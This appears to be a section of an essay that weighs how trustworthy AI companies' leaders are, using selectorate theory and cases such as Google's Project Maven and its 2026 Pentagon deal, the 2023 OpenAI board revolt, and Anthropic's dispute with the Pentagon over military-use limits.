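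An invented example shows how much depends on whether the checks survive. Suppose a democracy has a 60% chance of keeping its ruler under effective checks while it adopts AI, and an autocracy has a 10% chance of developing such checks. With checks, either ruler would treat people well 95% of the time. Without them, the democracy's ruler would treat people well 50% of the time and the autocracy's 30%, because elections tend to select better people and give them better habits. The overall chance of good treatment is 77% for the democracy (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50%) and about 37% for the autocracy.

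If the checks were certain to fail in both countries, the figures would be 50% and 30%. The democracy would still be the better choice, but its lead would be half as large and would depend entirely on the assumption about selection and habit. The evidence for that assumption is mixed. Elected politicians let people starve in Bengal and permitted forced sterilisation at home. Others gave up profitable trade to fight slavery, though mostly under pressure from voters who opposed it.

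The democracy's advantage might be smaller for non-citizens, even while its checks worked. Courts and elections mainly protect a country's own people, so foreigners have had to rely on citizens who cared about them or on governments that wanted something from them. Citizens might be in the same position if their votes stopped mattering, though whoever controlled the AI might still feel some loyalty to them.

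## What a company's record shows about its leaders

Private companies build the leading AI systems, so a chief executive, rather than a president, could be the first to control transformative AI. People already compare AI companies by their records, as the reader did in citing Anthropic's Glasswing project. But a company's leaders depend on directors, staff, customers and governments, and they may behave well to keep the support of any of these groups.

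### Who can remove a chief executive

Selectorate theorists treat companies much like states. In Farnam Street's summary of *The Dictator's Handbook*, millions of small shareholders have a nominal say in choosing the leader, while big institutional shareholders have real influence. The winning coalition is a handful of board members and senior managers. The book's example is Carly Fiorina, who became chief executive of Hewlett-Packard in 1999. She narrowly won a shareholder vote on a merger with Compaq in 2002, but the board dismissed her in 2005.

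The coalition can be even smaller where founders keep control. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, so they could force out any chief executive if they agreed to.

Many other people can hurt a company without having any say in who leads it.

| Group | What it can do | In the winning coalition? |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Dismiss the chief executive | Yes |
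| Large shareholders | Replace the directors | Often |
| Small shareholders | Vote, or sell their shares | Rarely |
| Staff | Stop work, leave or talk to journalists | Usually only senior managers |
| Customers | Buy from a rival | No |
| Lenders and suppliers | Withhold money, chips or computing power | Only if they also have a hold over the board |
| Regulators | Impose fines, refuse a licence or ban a product | Usually not |

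### The theorists' own evidence

In *The Political Economy of Corporate Fraud* (2004), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the theory on 372 randomly chosen American companies and 91 that faced fraud allegations between 1989 and 2001. They estimated W mainly from the number of officers and directors and the number of officers who received stock. They estimated S from the number of shares and how widely people held them.

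The loyalty norm works in a company as it does in a state. If a company has 12 insiders and 100 shareholders who could take their places, an insider who helps overthrow the chief executive has a 12% chance of being an insider under the next one. With a million such shareholders, the chance is about one in 83,000.

Among the companies with no fraud allegations, the results fitted the theory. Adding three people to the coalition went with a fall in executives' and directors' private rewards from about 4% of all benefits to about 3%, and with about 10% higher growth in the company's stock-market value. But the effect on performance weakened when Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared each company only with itself over time. That comparison was limited because they had about three years of data per company and many coalitions hardly changed. They also cite a study that found larger boards reduced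 a company's value.

Even if the result is sound, it is weak evidence of how a company would treat the public. The "public goods" in this study are dividends and a rising share price, which benefit every shareholder and nobody else. A company could provide both while selling a product that harms the public, such as tobacco.

A chief executive who needs many supporters is easier to dismiss, and so has more reason to hide poor performance. In the findings on fraud, companies with larger coalitions were more likely to face allegations within two years. Before and during the alleged fraud, the accused companies paid less to shareholders in dividends and less to their executives than similar companies did, while their market value grew normally. False accounts can prop up a share price, but they can't supply the cash for dividends. An investor who judged these managers by growth alone would have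 seen nothing wrong. Depending on many supporters can therefore lead a ruler to fake a good record.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also used data up to 1996 to predict fraud in later cases. Fraud allegations followed in 85% of the cases they put in the highest risk group and in fewer than 2.5% of those in the lowest. The 85% is misleadingly high because they included every fraud case they knew of but only a sample of other companies. In their sample, about one observation in ten preceded alleged fraud. If the true rate were one in a hundred, the figure for the highest group would be roughly a third. That would still be a useful warning of accounting fraud, but nobody has run a comparable test on how companies use power over outsiders.

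### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017, Google signed a contract to supply AI that analysed drone footage for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter against it and at least a dozen resigned, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). In June 2018, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019.

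None of the 4,000 employees could remove the chief executive, but they could leave, because their skills were in demand elsewhere. Google would have given up a lot to keep them. Its executives had played Maven down as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept (2018) reported that they expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

Suppose a fifth of that revenue, or $50 million, would have been profit, and replacing each specialist who left would have cost $1 million. The contract would then have stopped being profitable once 50 people a year left because of it, little more than 1% of those who signed. Even a leader who cared nothing about drone strikes would have had good reason to drop it. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what Google's leaders were aiming for.

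Other conduct by Google's leaders was more informative, because staff pressure didn't explain it. Google had tried to conceal the Maven contract by working through another firm. When it gave up Maven, it was still pursuing a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions. But it dropped out of that competition in October 2018, saying that the work might conflict with its new AI principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications.

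Eight years later, Google made the opposite choice in a similar situation. In April 2026, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and the number later reached about 1,000, according to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Sundar Pichai was Google's chief executive in both years, so a change of leader doesn't explain the difference.

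Staff had less power by then. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and the prospect of AI replacing engineers had weakened their position. After Maven, Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Several competitors had accepted similar terms, so the Pentagon could easily buy elsewhere.

The invented costs above show how the same aims could produce both decisions. If 2% of the people who signed each letter had left, Google would have lost 80 specialists in 2018 and 20 in 2026. Replacing them would have cost $80 million in 2018, more than the $50 million profit from Maven, and $20 million in 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* cites a Reuters report that deals like the 2026 one were worth up to $200 million each. If a fifth of that were profit, Google would have made up to $40 million. An indifferent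 leader would therefore drop Maven and sign the later deal.

Google's leaders may have had scruples. They withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon programme for drone swarms, officially for lack of resources, but Tom's Hardware reports that internal records showed the withdrawal followed an ethics review. Because Google claimed no moral credit for withdrawing, the decision is better evidence of scruples than a public pledge would be.

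Some employees have since tried to strengthen their position. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) describes a coming union vote among 1,200 staff at Google DeepMind's London office. Organisers want a contractual right to refuse certain work, including work on technology that would let armies automate killing. Like the dockworkers who won limits on automation, they are bargaining while their employer still needs them.

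### The revolt at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. A non-profit board controlled OpenAI at the time, and the company's investors had no vote. Formally, the winning coalition was a majority of the directors.

In practice, the directors needed the staff. Within days, 738 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, had offered them all jobs. Their departure would have hurt OpenAI far more than it hurt them, because the company would have lost almost everyone who knew how to build its models. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

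The directors' decision to reinstate him shows only that the threat worked. Their decision to dismiss him is more informative, because they risked the company's business to do it. According to the staff's letter, the directors had told executives that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. This suggests they cared about more than the company's success, though they may just not have foreseen the revolt.

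The episode reveals less about Altman's aims, because both a caring leader and an ambitious one would try to win the loyalty of the people they need, as he had. Many employees admired him, but they also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and that deal would have fallen through if the company had collapsed.

How OpenAI treated people who were leaving is better evidence, because the company no longer needed their work. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Altman said he had not known about this and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI dropped the terms only after the report. Former employees could still embarrass the company, so this does not show how it would treat people who had no power over it.

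The two revolts also had different purposes. Google's staff wanted to stop their employer from helping to target drone strikes, while OpenAI's wanted their chief executive back. A company that depends on its staff has to consider what they want, but what they want may not be good for anyone else.

### When AI does more of the work

The roughly 30 people at OpenAI who did not sign the letter could not have run the company alone in 2023. If AI had made that possible, the board could have accepted the signers' resignations and kept Altman out, as long as Microsoft kept supplying computing power. The same AI would let a chief executive ignore 4,000 signatures against a weapons contract.

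By late 2026, AI was doing much of the work at leading laboratories. Anthropic's model Claude wrote roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). The team also said that nobody has a complete picture of that code in mind. Employees can't object to misconduct they don't know about, and they may lose the ability to notice it even before they lose the ability to halt the work.

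METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and it thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

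Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and concluded that people remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the work. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in AI's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI sped up many tasks while people still decided what to do next.

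Google DeepMind therefore still depended on its staff, and a mass walkout would probably have badly disrupted its research. But a company can need far fewer people even while people remain involved in most of its work. Suppose 1,000 engineers make 10,000 changes to a company's code each week. If AI handles a tenth of the changes alone and cuts the human time needed for the rest to a tenth, 90 engineers can do the same work. A chief executive would have to keep 90 people loyal instead of 1,000, and could afford to make them rich. A company racing its competitors might prefer to keep all 1,000 and produce far more, but it could manage without most of them if they refused to work on something.

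A laboratory's past restraint is weak evidence of how it would behave if it needed only a few dozen staff, unless its leaders showed restraint when their employees weren't demanding it.

### Promises that companies kept or revised

Companies also make promises that limit what they can do later. How leaders treat a promise once keeping it would hurt the company is better evidence of their aims than the promise itself.

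**Google's pledge on weapons**

After the Maven protests, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons. It removed the list in February 2025 (Love, Solon and Alba, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025). Google argued that democracies should lead the development of AI. Executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis added that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that countries were competing for leadership in a more complicated world (The Star, *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons*, 2025).

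They may well have believed this. Someone who thinks democracies need better weapons could drop the pledge for moral reasons. But the pledge had cost Google less when fewer customers wanted military AI, so keeping it for seven years was weak evidence that Google would still keep it when the pressure grew. The pledge also gave nobody outside the company a veto, and Google could withdraw it by editing a web page.

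The researcher Alex Turner tried to stop the 2026 Pentagon deal from inside Google. By his account in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, senior managers privately insisted that the company would not give in, but it then quietly signed, so their assurances were no more reliable than its published pledge.

**Anthropic's limits on military use**

In early 2026, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept the same "any lawful purpose" terms. Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. In response, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the armed forces and all defence contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label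 in court.

Anthropic kept this commitment even when doing so hurt the company, which is considerably better evidence than an untested pledge. But the refusal also had benefits. Anthropic needs researchers who care about safety, and giving in might have driven some of them away. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits before signing its own Pentagon deal. Nolan reports that after the deal, at least one senior employee resigned and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. A self-interested Anthropic might have expected an even worse reaction if it gave in.

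In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped a commitment to stop training more powerful models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Like Google, it gave competition as a reason, arguing that stopping alone would not make anyone safer while competitors carried on.

Anthropic's leaders would therefore be easy to misjudge from either decision alone. They accepted a large loss to keep two limits on how customers could use their AI, but gave up a limit on how quickly they could build it. The second decision might be closer to the main temptation a controller would face, because slowing down would mean giving up power, while refusing a customer mainly means giving up money.

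Anthropic may face another test over its safety policy, which includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read Anthropic's report as showing that the company had already crossed that threshold. If Anthropic accepts that reading, its response will be better evidence about its leaders than the policy is.

### Dependence on a government

A company that no longer needed most of its staff would still need a government's permission to operate. The Pentagon could not dismiss Amodei, but it could order thousands of potential customers not to buy from his company. A state could also require a licence to train or run powerful models and threaten to withdraw it. The chief executive would then have to satisfy whoever decided on the licence, even if that person had no seat on the board.

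Google's contract already gives it no control or veto over the government's lawful operational decisions, IBTimes UK reports. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Nolan that Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful use the government wanted. Under those terms, the good character of Google's leaders would do little to protect someone under lawful surveillance.

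Replacing staff with AI could make a company easier to coerce. In 2018, Google's leaders could truthfully have told the Pentagon that engineers would leave if the company renewed its Maven contract. The risk of resignations made a refusal more believable and gave the leaders an excuse that didn't insult their customer. A chief executive who had automated the engineers' work would not have that excuse, or a workforce that could resign in protest if the government seized the company's AI.

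Government pressure also makes bad conduct harder to interpret. Google signed its deal two months after the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing similar terms. A leader who disliked the deal might have signed it to avoid similar punishment, just as a leader who was indifferent to Maven might have dropped it to keep his engineers.

Anyone who would trust a company with advanced AI because of its leaders' record therefore also has to judge the government that could give those leaders orders. If AI made the company powerful enough to defy that government, its leaders' own aims would matter far more. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon comes closest to being evidence about that situation, but Anthropic could refuse only as a supplier, and it still needed courts to protect it.
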